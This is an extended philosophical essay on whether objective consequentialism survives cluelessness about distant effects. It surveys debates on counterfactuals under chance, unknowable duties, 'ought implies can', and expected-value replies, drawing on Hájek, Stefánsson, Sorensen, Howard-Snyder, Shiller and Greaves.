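Stefánsson's partner is putting away the dishes. Hardly anyone would deny that if she had dropped the plate in her hand, it would have fallen to the floor. But on a common interpretation of quantum mechanics, there is a minute chance that it would have flown off sideways. She might also have dropped it with one hand to catch it with the other. If a chance of tails makes "the coin would have landed heads" untrue, then a chance of flying sideways seems to make "the plate would have fallen" untrue as well.

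Hájek accepts that most of the counterfactuals people utter are false, but he thinks many are close enough to the truth for everyday purposes, as "France is hexagonal" is. Anyone who can't believe this may suspect that his argument about the pub is also flawed.

Hannes Leitgeb offers a compromise, which is to require a very high chance instead of certainty. This keeps the claim about the plate true, but it leads to a contradiction. Suppose that 99% is high enough, and that a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one guaranteed winner never took place. If it had, ticket 1 would have lost, because its chance of losing would have been 99.9%. The same reasoning applies to each of the other tickets, so every ticket would have lost, although one was bound to win. This is why Hájek insists on a chance of exactly 1.

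But the case against long-run counterfactuals doesn't depend on who is right about the plate. With a million distant effects, the probability that helping was better overall was 50.4%, which is too low for anyone who requires a very high chance. So we can accept that the plate would have fallen and still deny that the pub would have led to a worse world. Hájek says that his case against objective consequentialism doesn't presuppose his general scepticism about counterfactuals. He grants that vague claims about the near future, such as that an evening in the pub would have been fun, are common sense, and that he departs from common sense in rejecting them.

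Logicians have found a different weakness in Hájek's reasoning about the coin. He argues roughly that if someone tossed it, there would be a chance of tails, so it could land tails, so it is false that it would land heads. In a blog post, *Kocurek on chance and would*, Schwarz discusses Alexander Kocurek's observation that this reasoning leads to trouble when the "if" clause includes the result as well as the toss. "If someone had tossed the coin and it had landed heads, it would have landed heads" is trivially true, even though a coin that lands heads did have a chance of landing tails. So a chance of the opposite result doesn't always make a "would" false. Hájek's rule gets this example right, because the chance of heads *given a toss that lands heads* is 1. The rule still makes "the coin would have landed heads" false when the "if" clause mentions only the toss.

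Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Hájek's 2024 paper. The most developed answer predates the paper, and Hájek discusses that answer at length.

### The realist reply

Several philosophers hold that there is always a fact about what would have happened, no matter how chancy the world is or how vague the "if" clause is. Hájek names John Hawthorne, Sarah Moss, Moritz Schulz and Orri Stefánsson, and traces the idea back to the followers of the theologian Luis de Molina, who were mainly concerned with what people would freely do. He uses the term *counterfactual plenitude* for the doctrine that, for any "if" clause, there is a whole world that would have been actual had the clause been true.

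Stefánsson retells two stories by Stalnaker. In the first, Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a fair coin, but someone runs off with it before they can see how it landed. One brother is sure it landed heads and the other is sure it landed tails. Neither has any reason for his belief, but one of them is right. In the second, the thief takes the coin before they can toss it, and they argue about how it would have landed. Stalnaker thought there is little temptation here to say that one of them must be right, but Stefánsson thinks one of them is right. He points out that if the brothers were arguing about whether they are brains in vats, no observation could settle that either, yet almost everyone would agree that one of them was right.

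On Stefánsson's view, the lucky brother is right because of a *counterfact*, a basic fact about what would have happened that doesn't follow from anything that does happen. His formal theory uses more than one possible world to describe reality. For the stolen coin, we can use a pair of worlds, the actual one, where nobody tosses it, and the one that would have been actual if somebody had. Two complete descriptions of reality could agree about every detail of the actual world and differ only in whether the coin lands heads or tails in the other.

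Nobody can observe a counterfact directly, but Stefánsson gives an account of how to form beliefs about one. A person's credence that C would have happened if A had should equal the chance of C given A. If she is unsure of that chance, her credence should equal the average of the chances she considers possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Suppose a coin was never tossed, and she thinks it equally likely that the coin is fair and that it has a 0.9 chance of landing heads. Her credence that it would have landed heads if tossed should be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7. On this account, watching many plates fall is good evidence that a similar plate would have fallen. In *Some theses about the chances of counterfactuals* (2024), Dorr presents joint work with Hawthorne that equates the objective *chance* that C would happen if A did with the chance of C given A, where that is defined.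 They also accept conditional excluded middle.

Most people would say they are 50% confident that a fair coin that was never tossed would have landed heads if it had been. If Lewis and Hájek are right that this counterfactual is false, people should say 0%. Beliefs of this kind are probably the realists' best evidence. Moss's *Subjunctive Credences and Semantic Humility* (2012) argues that several leading theories conflict with these ordinary intuitions. In her view, a theory should explain what would make a counterfactual true without settling whether it is true.

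Hájek can reply that people who say "50%" are answering a slightly different question. They mean that if someone had tossed the coin, heads would have been 50% probable, which is true on his account. Both sides can explain the answer, so it doesn't show which is right, although the realist takes it more literally.

The way people talk offers some further support for conditional excluded middle. Todd, Rabern and Schwarz report in *Illusions of Commutativity* that the principle has recently become more popular, partly because people seem to treat "it's not the case that it would have landed heads" as meaning "it would not have landed heads". If the two did mean the same, Lewis's denial that the coin would have landed heads would commit him to saying that it would not have. However, people can convey more by denying a sentence than follows from the denial. For example, "I don't think it will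 rain" usually conveys "I think it won't rain", even though a person might have no opinion either way.

Realists can also appeal to truths about the future. Someone who is about to toss a coin says "it will land heads", and it does. Many people would say that the prediction was already true, although the result was still a matter of chance. "Would" is the past tense of "will", so perhaps counterfactuals are predictions from a starting point that never occurred, and can be true in the same way. If so, "she would have entered at the 17th millisecond" sounds odd only because the speaker couldn't know it. The claim might still be true. Similarly, the epistemic account of vagueness holds that a sharp line divides heaps from non-heaps, but nobody can know where it is.

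| View | "The untossed coin would have landed heads" | "Either it would have landed heads or it would not have" | "The pub would have led to a worse world" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | False | False | False |
| Stalnaker (1981) | Indeterminate | True | Indeterminate |
| Hájek | False | False | False |
| Stefánsson | True or false, but nobody can know which | True | True or false, but nobody can know which |

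The last column assumes that some of the histories that could have followed from going to the pub are better than the actual one and others are worse.

### What could make such facts true?

Hájek thinks that the comparison with the future fails. We can check a prediction about a coin toss once the coin has landed. Some predictions can never be checked this way, such as "A city will never be built here" (an example he takes from Michael Dummett), but if that prediction is true, ordinary facts about what gets built where make it true. No landing ever makes it true that the untossed coin would have landed heads. The comparison with vague words has a similar problem. If there is a sharp line between heaps and non-heaps, it presumably depends in some complicated way on how people use the word "heap", whereas a counterfact about the coin doesn't depend on anything anyone does.

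Realists also need an enormous number of these facts, one for every possible "if" clause, each covering an entire history. And since these facts could presumably have been different, there must be further facts about how they would have been different, and so on without end.

Stefánsson doesn't deny that this is strange. He says that every answer to scepticism about counterfactuals has some counterintuitive consequence, and that denying obvious truths about falling plates is also counterintuitive. He adds that some philosophers think quantum mechanics already requires basic facts about what is possible or probable, in addition to facts about what actually happens. If it does, we shouldn't reject counterfacts merely for being facts of this kind.

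This is a reasonable defence of the claim about the plate, but consequentialists need much more. Stefánsson notes that his answer to the sceptic doesn't depend on conditional excluded middle. It requires only that some counterfacts exist, including those behind the ordinary claims people accept. But the evening in the pub has a definite total value only if there are counterfacts about every later birth and coin toss, and about the millisecond at which she would have come in. Stefánsson does accept facts of that last kind. He believes there is a single way in which someone would have done a thing he never did, and calls this a bullet he is willing to bite. The plate example gives him some reason to accept this, because whether the plate would have reached the floor depends on whether she would have dropped it in order to catch it. But that requires only a fact about roughly how she would have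 dropped it, not about the exact millisecond.

Counterfacts also lead to an odd result in ethics. Imagine two universes in which exactly the same things happen, including the person helping the old lady. If counterfacts are independent of what happens, going to the pub instead would have led to a better world in one universe and a worse world in the other. Helping was therefore wrong in the first universe and right in the second, although nothing that anyone does, feels or undergoes is different. A consequentialist could accept this, but consequentialism is attractive largely because it makes right and wrong depend on what happens to people, and here they depend on something else.

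Hájek's remaining objection is that the truth of a counterfactual depends on the context in which someone says it. Suppose the person only ever goes to the pub when a friend rings, and today nobody rang. One speaker might say that if she had gone, she would have been with a friend, because a friend would have rung. Another might say she would have drunk alone, because nobody did. Each can be right, depending on whether the conversation allows speakers to suppose a different past. If rightness depends on counterfactuals, whether she acted rightly also seems to depend on who is talking and what they have in mind.

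That objection is easier to meet. A consequentialist can say that the relevant counterfactuals for ethics are those that keep the past fixed up to the choice, since the agent can't change whether the friend rang. This doesn't settle every detail, as the arbitrary rules about neurons showed, but it removes the most troubling kind of dependence on who is speaking.

### Clumsiness

Suppose the realists are right about exact acts, and God tells the person which ones turn out well. If she enters the pub at the 17th millisecond, a wonderful future will follow, and if she enters at the 18th, a terrible one. She would be no better off, because she can't aim at a particular millisecond. Nor could she exactly control the movements of her hands once inside, or anything else she did that evening. Hájek calls this problem *clumsiness* and thinks it is worse than cluelessness, because it would remain even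 if she knew everything.

He presents it as a dilemma about what consequentialists are supposed to evaluate. She can decide to go to the pub, but that option leaves too much open to determine a single future. "Entering at the 17th millisecond and moving each hand in exactly this way" may come closer, but she can't decide to do that rather than something almost identical. Perhaps she can time her entry to within a second but not a tenth of a second. Even a tenth of a second contains a hundred milliseconds, so her options become too precise to choose between long before they are precise enough to determine what follows.

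Jean-Paul Vessel described a similar problem in a 2003 paper that Hájek discusses. A powerful demon invites a utilitarian named Sam to toss a coin, and the consequences will be radically different depending on how it lands. Even if the world is deterministic, Sam lacks the dexterity to make the coin land as he wishes. Vessel is sympathetic to objective consequentialism, and rather than rejecting it, he draws a conclusion about logic. He argues that if Sam tosses the coin and it lands heads, it doesn't follow that it *would* land heads if he tossed it.

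Stalnaker and Lewis both accept that inference, because no world is more similar to the actual world than the actual world itself. Hájek shares Vessel's doubts about it. If they are right, the problem also affects actions that people do perform. The person helped the old lady, and one particular history followed. But if consequentialists judge every option by what *would* follow from it, there may be no truth about what would follow from helping either.

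Clumsiness may not add much to the argument against a thoroughgoing realist. Someone who accepts Stefánsson's view believes there is a fact about the exact millisecond at which the agent would enter the pub if she simply decided to go. God could then tell her, "If you decide to go, it will turn out well," after allowing for the few seconds she spends listening. She wouldn't have to aim at anything, only choose the pub, which she can do. Clumsiness is a serious problem for someone who, like Greaves, relies on precisely described acts to fix the future. A realist can avoid it, but only by accepting a basic fact about the exact millisecond at which she would have entered a pub she never went to.

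## Can a value that nobody could ever know make an action right?

Suppose the realists about counterfactuals are right, so that helping the old lady led to either a better or a worse future than an evening in the pub would have, but nobody can ever know which. *Objective consequentialism* is the view that the right action is the objectively best one. If it is true, the person who helped her may have acted wrongly, and nobody could ever find out. Some philosophers take this as a reason to reject the view. Others reply that a moral theory can be true even if nobody can use it.

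### Ignorance and truth

Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares Lenman's argument with scepticism about the external world. Metaphysical realism is, roughly, the view that the world exists independently of what anyone thinks about it. Sceptics point out that a brain in a vat, given the right electrical signals, would have the same experiences as someone crossing a road, so nobody can be certain that the road is there. Few people conclude that there is no fact about whether the road is there. Dorsey holds that cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than this scepticism troubles realists, and that anyone who gives up consequentialism because of cluelessness is in an awkward position.

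Someone could use Lenman's reasoning to argue against realism, the view that the world is independent of our minds. The argument would be that if realism were true, nobody could tell whether they have hands, but people can tell, so realism is false. George Berkeley argued in roughly this way in the eighteenth century, and most philosophers would sooner reject one of his premises than accept his conclusion.

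Realists usually reject the premise that realism makes knowledge impossible. They think people know that they have hands, even if they can't rule out every story in which they are brains in vats. A consequentialist can't as easily say that people know which of two actions will make the next thousand years go better. The vat is far-fetched, whereas ordinary biology shows that a short delay changes who is born. So the comparison supports the claim that ignorance alone doesn't refute a theory, but it doesn't give consequentialists the realist's usual grounds for saying that people have the knowledge in question.

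A post on the Effective Altruism Forum with the same title as Lenman's paper, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, defends the same claim by analogy with free will. Someone who believes that determinism rules out free will can infer from determinism that nobody has free will, but it would be wishful thinking to start from free will and infer that determinism is false. In the same way, the post argues, we have to settle what matters before we can ask whether people can track it. If they can't track it at all, that is sad, but it doesn't show that doing good is unimportant.

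In the post's example, opening a box from the gods will either cause a future holocaust or prevent one, and nobody can tell which. The person holding the box may have no reason to choose either way, but she should care enormously about the result and wish she knew more. Lenman accepts that unforeseeable consequences may matter a great deal, but denies that they matter *morally*, any more than the consequences of an earthquake do. The post replies that a good person cares about earthquakes too. That is true, but we can wish that an earthquake had never happened without thinking that anyone acted wrongly. The box shows that unknowable consequences matter, but not that they make actions right or wrong, which is what objective consequentialists need to show.

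Objective consequentialists also need evidence for their theory, and Silva argues in *Debunking Objective Consequentialism* that cluelessness takes much of it away. Consequentialists support their view largely by its ability to explain firm moral judgements, such as the judgement that it would be wrong to drop an atomic bomb near a city just to observe the effects. If objective consequentialism is true, whether the bombing would be wrong depends on all its consequences, so nobody knows that it would be wrong, and the judgement can't serve as evidence. If the theory is false, people may well know that the bombing would be wrong, but the judgement would then be evidence for a false theory.

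Silva grants for the sake of argument that an action with terrible effects in the near term very probably has terrible total value, but he argues that this isn't enough for us to know that it does. Most philosophers think that someone with a losing lottery ticket who hasn't heard the result doesn't know that it lost, however long the odds, because they could so easily be mistaken. Silva compares history to a lottery in which ten people choose one digit each, from 1 to 5, and each also picks the person who chooses next. Any given ticket will almost certainly lose, but it would have won if a few people had chosen slightly differently. Similarly, a few different decisions might lead from a mass shooting to stricter gun laws that save more people than the shooting killed.

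This argument assumes that a justified belief has to be knowledge, or at least something the believer could reasonably take to be knowable. Philosophers who think a high probability is enough to justify a belief will reject that assumption. But even on their view, the belief that helping the old lady was better overall would be unjustified, because its probability is only 50.4%.

A consequentialist could instead rely on cases in which hardly anything happens afterwards, which Slater calls "closed scenarios" in *The Journal of Ethics*. If a comet will kill everyone tomorrow, a person can assess all the consequences of comforting a frightened neighbour tonight and check whether consequentialism gives the right answer. Such cases can support the claim that consequences matter when they all happen soon, but they give little support to the claim Lenman disputes, that effects a thousand years away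 can make an action wrong.

### Duties nobody can discover

Someone faces two buttons. One will save the city of Greensboro, and pushing the other or doing nothing will destroy it. She has no way of knowing which button is which. In *Unknowable Obligations*, Sorensen (1995) says that she ought to guess correctly and push the button that saves the city. He thinks people can have duties they cannot discover.

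Sider (1995), in *Sorensen on Unknowable Obligations*, defends the opposite principle, that an act is a duty only if the agent can know that it is. Someone who pushes the wrong button can say that she had no way of knowing. This seems a good excuse, and it is odd to insist that someone with a good excuse did wrong. Sorensen's side can reply that the excuse protects her only from *blame*. Sider thinks that some such condition holds for blame, but he is less sure that it holds for duty. If it holds only for blame, a person whose help at the crossing leads to a distant war has acted wrongly, but nobody can blame her for it.

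Sorensen argues that people shouldn't be able to escape their duties by staying ignorant. Suppose a woman inherits money and worries that her parents' will requires her to give some of it to charity, so she burns the will unread. If duties must be knowable, she no longer has a duty to give. Sider accepts this, but adds that she had a duty not to burn the will. Sorensen replies that she might have arranged not to know about that duty either, and so on without end. Sider answers that each such arrangement would itself be wrong, and that after a few rounds it is hard to imagine what the woman would be doing. Bruno (2024) discusses the same difficulty for blame and thinks people keep themselves ignorant more often than one might expect.

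But the woman could have read the will, whereas nobody could have known the distant effects of helping an old lady. Someone can therefore agree with Sorensen that deliberate ignorance doesn't cancel a duty and still deny that unforeseeable effects create one. The buttons are a better example, although whoever wired them presumably knows the answer.

Another of Sorensen's arguments is about indeterminate duties. Suppose it is indeterminate whether a man is obliged to vote. People can know only what is true, so he can't know that he is obliged. If duties have to be knowable, it follows that he is not obliged, which contradicts the supposition that the question has no definite answer. Sider replies that the indeterminacy implies only that it isn't *definitely* true that he is obliged, not that it isn't true, so the argument fails at its first step.

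Sider's reply depends on what "indeterminate" means. If it means that no answer is true, as on the usual view of Holmes's hairs, then the man at the roadside can't know that he is obliged, and the argument works. But its conclusion may be acceptable. If there is no fact about whether helping or going to the pub is better, a defender of knowable duties can say that he definitely has no duty to choose the better one.

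### Beating Karpov

Most philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can". For example, someone who can't swim has no duty to swim out to a drowning child. Howard-Snyder (1997), in *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, argues that objective consequentialism violates this principle. She imagines that something important depends on her beating Anatoly Karpov, a former world chess champion. She can move the pieces, and at least one series of moves open to her would beat him, but she can't beat him. Likewise, she can perform each of the actions available to her, and one of them would have the best consequences, but she can't produce those consequences because she can't tell which action it is. If "ought" implies "can", it is false that she ought to produce them.

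In Howard-Snyder's sense, a person *can* do something only if choosing to do it would make it very likely that she does it. Pete Sampras could ace most tennis players in this sense, even if he sometimes missed. A fluke doesn't count, just as drawing a red card from a shuffled pack doesn't show that someone can draw red cards at will. If an opponent insists that a lucky winner could win, Howard-Snyder is willing to give objective consequentialism a one in a billion chance of being true, since guessing the best actions over a long period is about as unlikely as beating Karpov at chess.

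Elsewhere in the paper she requires only that trying would significantly *raise* the probability of success. The person at the roadside doesn't meet this condition either, because choosing the option with the better foreseeable effects hardly raises her chance of choosing the one that is better overall.

Carlson (1999), in *The Oughts and Cans of Objective Consequentialism*, uses a broader sense of "can". A person can perform an action if there is *some* description of it under which she would succeed if she tried. If Howard-Snyder tried to play the particular moves that would win, she would succeed and so beat Karpov. In this sense she can beat him, although she would fail if she tried only to "beat Karpov".

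Carlson also argues that objective consequentialism survives even if his opponent is right about "can". The theory requires the particular act that happens to have the best consequences, such as moving a certain pawn, rather than an act of the general type "producing the best consequences", and people can perform the particular act in either sense of "can". Howard-Snyder objects that the theory then becomes an enormous list of unrelated instructions, such as "move this pawn", "check your email" and "take two steps to the left". Vuko Andrić, who also thinks the theory is compatible with "ought implies can", answers convincingly that the instructions are related because each act on the list has the best consequences. That fact explains why each act is a duty, but producing the best consequences isn't a further duty that someone has to know how to carry out.

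If people can do whatever they would succeed in doing under some description, they can do a great deal. Anyone with a keyboard can press the keys that would produce an article explaining how to cure AIDS. Wiland (2005), in *Monkeys, Typewriters, and Objective Consequentialism*, concludes that if objective consequentialism is true, people almost never act rightly, because they could almost certainly do something else with better consequences.

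In *Reflections on Consequentialism*, Bergström (1996) imagines that he is about to go to the cinema, but could use the same money to buy any one of ten thousand unsold lottery tickets. Ticket 4711 will win a million dollars, which he could give to Oxfam. He would get that ticket if he asked for it, so objective consequentialism implies that he ought to ask for it and that going to the cinema is wrong. Bergström finds this unacceptable because nobody can act on such a requirement. He proposes that an act is a duty only if the agent could know, or have good reason to believe, that it has the feature that makes it a duty.

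Objective consequentialists therefore face an uncomfortable choice, because Howard-Snyder's narrow sense of "can" forces them to rely on Carlson's distinction between a type of act and a particular act, while Carlson's broad sense implies that almost everything anyone does is wrong. In Vranas (2007), *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, "can" means having both the ability and the opportunity. This doesn't settle the matter, because the person in front of the buttons clearly has the opportunity to save Greensboro, and the dispute is over whether her ignorance takes away the ability. Mozaffar Qizilbash, commenting on Howard-Snyder's paper, thinks that she underestimates the defence that limits the theory to acts people can perform, but that "ought implies can" counts against even this limited version. Howard-Snyder defended her original argument in *Response to Carlson and Qizilbash* (1999).

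A consequentialist can avoid much of this trouble by ranking actions from better to worse without calling all but the best wrong. Helping the old lady could then be objectively better than going to the pub, even though both are far worse than typing out a cure for AIDS. The agent can do either of the first two in anyone's sense of "can", so arguments about ability don't affect that comparison.

### Does the old lady still count?

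Lenman also objects that consequentialism gives people only an extremely weak reason to prevent the harms they can see. If the distant effects of saving a life are so vast, he argues, the life itself is "a drop in the ocean".

The best reply is that a life doesn't become less valuable because other lives are also at stake, as the MIT OpenCourseWare handout points out. In the random-walk model, the old lady's safe crossing adds 10 to the total however the million distant effects turn out. The chance that those 10 units decide which option is better is very small, but Lenman seems to treat that chance as if it were the size of the benefit. People often have a strong reason to do something that will probably make no difference. A lifeguard who sees a child disappear under the water should dive in even if the chance of reaching the child in time is tiny.

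The same reply deals with another of Lenman's worries. Some trivial actions may have no large distant effects. If such effects weakened the reasons people can see, a consequentialist would have a stronger reason to do something trivial than to save a life, which is absurd. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* answers that distant effects don't weaken those reasons at all.

So the old lady's safety keeps its full value, but under objective consequentialism rightness depends on the whole sum of values, and her safety is only one term in it. The person at the roadside knows only that term and needs a further reason to act on it.

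### A standard without a method

Consequentialists usually answer that they never meant their theory as a way of making decisions. They distinguish a *standard of rightness*, an account of what makes actions right, from a method for deciding what to do. Bergström traces the distinction to Henry Sidgwick in the nineteenth century, and quotes clear statements of it by Eugene Bales and Peter Railton from the 1970s and 1980s. Railton treats objective consequentialism as a standard. He counts trying to work out which action would do the most good, and then doing it, as a method, and he thinks it is an empirical question when people should use it. Someone who stopped to calculate at every road crossing might do less good than someone who was kind out of habit.

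This distinction makes sense when people can check the method against the standard. Someone saving for retirement wants the investments that will be worth most in thirty years. She can't identify them now, but she can look at how different ways of investing have done over past thirty-year periods and choose one with a good record. No way of making moral decisions has such a record, because nobody has ever observed the total value of an action.

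Choosing a method is also an action with distant effects. Lenman argues that objective consequentialists could justify a method only by its actual results, which would require knowledge they lack. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout replies that people may be largely but not completely clueless, and that this could make an important difference.

Suppose, in the random-walk model, that a million people face choices like the one at the roadside, and each takes the option with the foreseeable advantage of 10. If the distant effects of different choices are independent, and are as likely to be good as bad, the standard deviation of their sum is 1,000 × √1,000,000, or one million. The foreseeable advantages add up to ten million, so the method almost certainly does better overall than always choosing the other option, although it picks the better action only 50.4% of the time. But if each distant effect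 of helping has a 49.9% chance of being good instead of 50%, each choice loses about 2,000 on average, and the method makes the world worse by about two billion. To show that the method works, someone would have to rule out a bias of a tenth of a percentage point in effects that last for centuries.

Bergström examines Tännsjö's attempt to recommend a method anyway. Tännsjö believes that trying to maximise expected value will probably give people better results in the long run than any other strategy, but he admits that there is no good argument for this. He adds that people who try it at least concentrate only on what matters, so they are doing their best. Bergström replies that the method relies on probabilities, which have no moral importance under the objective standard, and that objective consequentialists therefore have no reason to adopt it. He would instead keep ordinary rules, such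 as keeping promises and preferring the better foreseeable consequences, which each hold "other things being equal". He thinks people can reasonably accept these rules without deriving them from any deeper standard.

Some of this may be too pessimistic. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns against treating questions that are hard to answer as if nobody could ever answer them. Historians might one day find that some kinds of action tend to have good effects over several generations. But they would have to learn this in time for people to use it, and events in later centuries could still reverse the result.

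Slater thinks consequentialists can accept that people almost never know the moral status of what they do, since this ignorance doesn't make the theory false. He doubts that this will satisfy many readers, and suggests that their dissatisfaction may reveal what they want from a moral theory. Someone who wants to know only what *makes* one action better than another can accept an answer that depends on facts nobody will ever discover. But the person at the roadside also has to decide whether to stop, so she needs something she can assess before she acts, such as the probabilities of the possible outcomes.

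## Can probabilities give actions a definite value?

Before she stops to help, the person at the roadside cannot know what her choice will lead to, but she may know something about how probable various results are. Hájek thinks consequentialists should rely on those probabilities and stop making claims about what would have happened otherwise. On his proposal, which builds on work by Frank Jackson and Greaves, the right action is the one with the highest expected value:

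EV(*A*) = Σ P(*O* given *A*) × V(*O*)

Here *O* stands for each possible outcome, P(*O* given *A*) is the probability of that outcome given that the agent does *A*, V(*O*) is its value, and Σ means we add up the results for all the outcomes.

This avoids the trouble with actions that nobody performs. Perhaps nothing could make it true that an untossed coin would have landed heads, but a fair coin has a 1/2 chance of landing heads given a toss, whether or not anyone tosses it. The formula also implies that it is bad for the psychopath to connect the doomsday device. If connecting it has a 1/2 chance of killing 8 billion people, the expected loss is 4 billion lives, and we can calculate this without saying how the coin would land.

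### Only the difference matters

An action's expected value is a sum over every possible future, and nobody could calculate it. Fred Feldman concluded that people are even more clueless about expected value than about actual value. Greaves replies that nobody needs either total in order to compare two actions. Subtracting one sum from the other gives

EV(help) − EV(pub) = Σ [P(*O* given help) − P(*O* given pub)] × V(*O*).

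An outcome that is equally probable whether or not the agent helps adds nothing to the difference between the two expected values, however good or bad it is. Suppose the old lady's safe crossing is worth 10 and an extra dictator in the twenty-second century is worth −1,000,000. If the probability of the dictator is 30% whatever the agent does, that risk lowers both expected values by 300,000, and the difference between them is still 10. The same is true if the probability is 3% or 60%, so the agent doesn't need to know which it is.

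However, if helping raised the probability of the dictator by one in 100,000, that would contribute −10 and cancel the benefit of the crossing. So the proposal helps her only if distant outcomes are almost exactly as probable whichever option she chooses.

### Chances and the pegboard

In the first version of the proposal, the probabilities are *chances*, objective probabilities that don't depend on what anyone believes, such as the chance that a radioactive atom will decay within an hour. Chances are much less sensitive to small details than outcomes are. Entering the pub a millisecond later may change who is born, but it hardly changes the chance that some dictator will be born. So it no longer matters if the agent is too clumsy to enter at a particular millisecond.

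Hájek illustrates this with a Galton board, a vertical board with rows of pegs. A ball released at the top bounces left or right at each row until it lands in one of the bins at the bottom. Nobody can predict where a particular ball will land, but many balls form a bell-shaped heap centred below the point of release. Moving that point to the left moves the whole heap left. Hájek thinks the consequences of actions are often like this. Nobody can trace everything that follows from a donation to Oxfam or from a killing spree, but we can be almost certain that the possible consequences of the killing spree are centred on a lower value than those of the donation.

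The random-walk model is similar. With a million distant effects, the two heaps are each a thousand or more units wide and their centers are only 10 units apart, so they overlap almost completely, but one is still definitely to the right of the other.

But the heap follows the release point only because the pegs on the left deflect balls the same way as those on the right. If the pegs on the left leaned slightly to the right, moving the release point left might move the heap right. With a real board, we can drop a thousand balls to see where they land. We can observe only one history, though, so we need some other reason to think that nothing in it works like the leaning pegs.

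### Do the chances themselves become alike?

Shiller offers a reason that assumes the fundamental laws of nature are chancy. He divides possible futures into kinds and measures the *probability shift* between two actions, which is half the sum of the differences in each kind's probability. If one way of tossing a coin gives heads a 60% chance and another gives it 50%, the probabilities of heads and tails each differ by 0.1, so the shift is (0.1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.1.

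In one of his examples, one coin lands heads 98% of the time and another lands tails 98% of the time. Someone starts with one of them and switches coins whenever a toss goes against the current coin's bias. On the first toss, the chance of heads is 98% or 2%, depending on the starting coin. By the tenth toss it is about 83% or 17%, and by the hundredth it is 50.8% or 49.2%, a difference of about 0.017. The effect of the starting coin has almost disappeared by then, because later tosses could change the result as much as the first one could.

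Shiller thinks that history works in much the same way. Over two thousand years, any battle, plague or marriage could have reversed any tendency of Richard's mercy to make the twentieth century worse. Sparing Angie raised the chance that Hitler would be born, since he could only be her descendant. But it may hardly have changed the chance that somebody *like* him would come to power. Similarly, placing the three of diamonds on top of a deck doesn't change the chance of drawing any particular card after a fair shuffle.

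In his general argument, Shiller treats the futures that remain open if the person helps, and those that remain open if she goes to the pub, as two random samples of all the futures that were open before she chose. He does so because coincidences determine which futures remain open in each case. Two large random samples from the same population resemble each other, as two opinion polls of a million people would.

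To show that the samples are large enough, he imagines rating every second of a life from −2,000 to 2,000. The combined value of a quintillion (10¹⁸) eighty-year lives then has about 10³¹ possible totals. A fair shuffle of a single deck of cards has about 10⁶⁷ possible results. If each result leads to a different future, there are about 10³⁶ futures for every possible total.

If the samples really are random, the distant future barely affects the comparison. The average of a random sample typically differs from the population average by the population's standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size. Suppose there are 10⁶⁷ equally likely futures spread over a range of 10³¹ points, where one point is a tiny improvement in one second of one life. The typical difference is then at most about two thousandths of a point.

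This result depends on there being no systematic tendency at all. Suppose that helping the old lady moved a probability of 10⁻²⁰ from the best of Shiller's possible futures to the worst. The expected loss would be 10¹¹ points, or more than a year and a half of the best possible life, which is far more than one safe crossing is worth. The effect on probabilities therefore has to fade almost completely before it stops mattering to expected value. Shiller says that a probability shift of 10⁻²⁰ between genocide and no genocide would not make an action's consequences massive, which seems right as a claim about how sensitive history is to small events, but not about expected value.

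An action's effect on later probabilities can also stop fading. Suppose that before each toss there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the coin in use becomes permanent, so that nobody ever uses another. The heads-biased coin then has a 51.2% chance of becoming permanent if it came first and a 48.8% chance if it didn't, and this difference of 2.4 percentage points never goes away. Human extinction would be permanent in this sense. Shiller accepts that some special actions have lasting effects on the far future, but thinks that routine ones don't. This is plausible for helping someone across a road, though it's plausible because nobody can think of a lasting tendency, rather than because anyone has looked and found none.

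### Which chances count?

Shiller's argument requires chances in the fundamental laws. If the world is deterministic, those laws give every event a chance of 0 or 1, and Jonathan Schaffer has argued that events then have no other chances. Other philosophers of science think that a coin in a deterministic world can still have a chance of 1/2 of landing heads, because a true description of coins that leaves out the positions of their atoms assigns it that chance. In genetics, for example, a cross between two plants can have a 1/4 chance of producing offspring with two copies of a certain gene, even if the laws of physics already determined what a particular seedling would inherit.

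If both views of the coin are legitimate, an action can have two objective expected values. If the physical state of the world guarantees that the psychopath's coin will land tails, connecting the device has no chance of killing anyone at the level of atoms, but a 1/2 chance of killing everyone at the level of coins. A consequentialist has to say which of these expected values counts.

The higher-level chance gives the verdict most people want. A consequentialist could defend using it by arguing that we blame people only for what they control, and that they control whether they connect a device but not how the atoms in a coin are arranged. That is sensible, but it adds a view about blame to a theory that was supposed to judge actions only by their results. It also leaves open which higher-level chance to use. The chance of a fall may differ among women of the old lady's age, people who cross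 that road and people who walk arm in arm with a stranger, and she belongs to all three groups.

Choosing the lower level brings back the problem of the exact millisecond, because under determinism "she goes to the pub" gives later events a chance of 0 or 1 only when combined with a full description of the state of the world.

Hájek assumes that every relevant proposition has a chance, but he doesn't choose between theories of chance. He counts the broad scope of Barry Loewer's account, the "Mentaculus", in its favour. If an account of that kind is right, there may be one privileged set of chances after all.

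Mikayla Kelley and Daniel Nolan raised the worry that many of the chances Hájek needs may not exist. Hájek replies partly by appealing to David Lewis's *Principal Principle*, which, like Stefánsson's rule for counterfactuals, sets a person's credence equal to the chance, or to an average of the chances she considers possible. He argues that since people can have rational credences about almost anything, there should be chances of almost everything. But he concedes that this may show only that rational credences *commit* people to such chances, and people can be committed to things that don't exist. The principle, as it stands, also doesn't specify which level of chance to use. Anyone who knew that the atoms guaranteed tails should expect tails, which suggests that the lower-level chance is the better guide to belief, although the higher-level chance gave the better result in the psychopath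 case.

### The symmetry argument

The second version of the proposal uses the agent's credences instead of chances. The person at the roadside has no idea how likely a dictator is in the twenty-second century, but she may have good reason to be equally confident of one whether she helps or not. Greaves argues for this by pairing two hypotheses:

- Helping would lead to the dictator, and going to the pub would not.
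- Going to the pub would lead to the dictator, and helping would not.

For every story about how helping might produce a dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which going to the pub does. So the agent should have the same credence, *p*, in each story. The first contributes −1,000,000 × *p* to the difference in expected value and the second contributes +1,000,000 × *p*, so their sum is zero whatever *p* is. If the dictator would arise either way, or neither way, the contribution is also zero.

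The same reasoning applies to every other effect like this, so the foreseeable effects alone determine which action has the higher expected value. Greaves calls this kind of ignorance *simple cluelessness* and thinks it is harmless. In the random-walk model, helping has only a 50.4% chance of being better overall, but its expected value is higher by the full 10.

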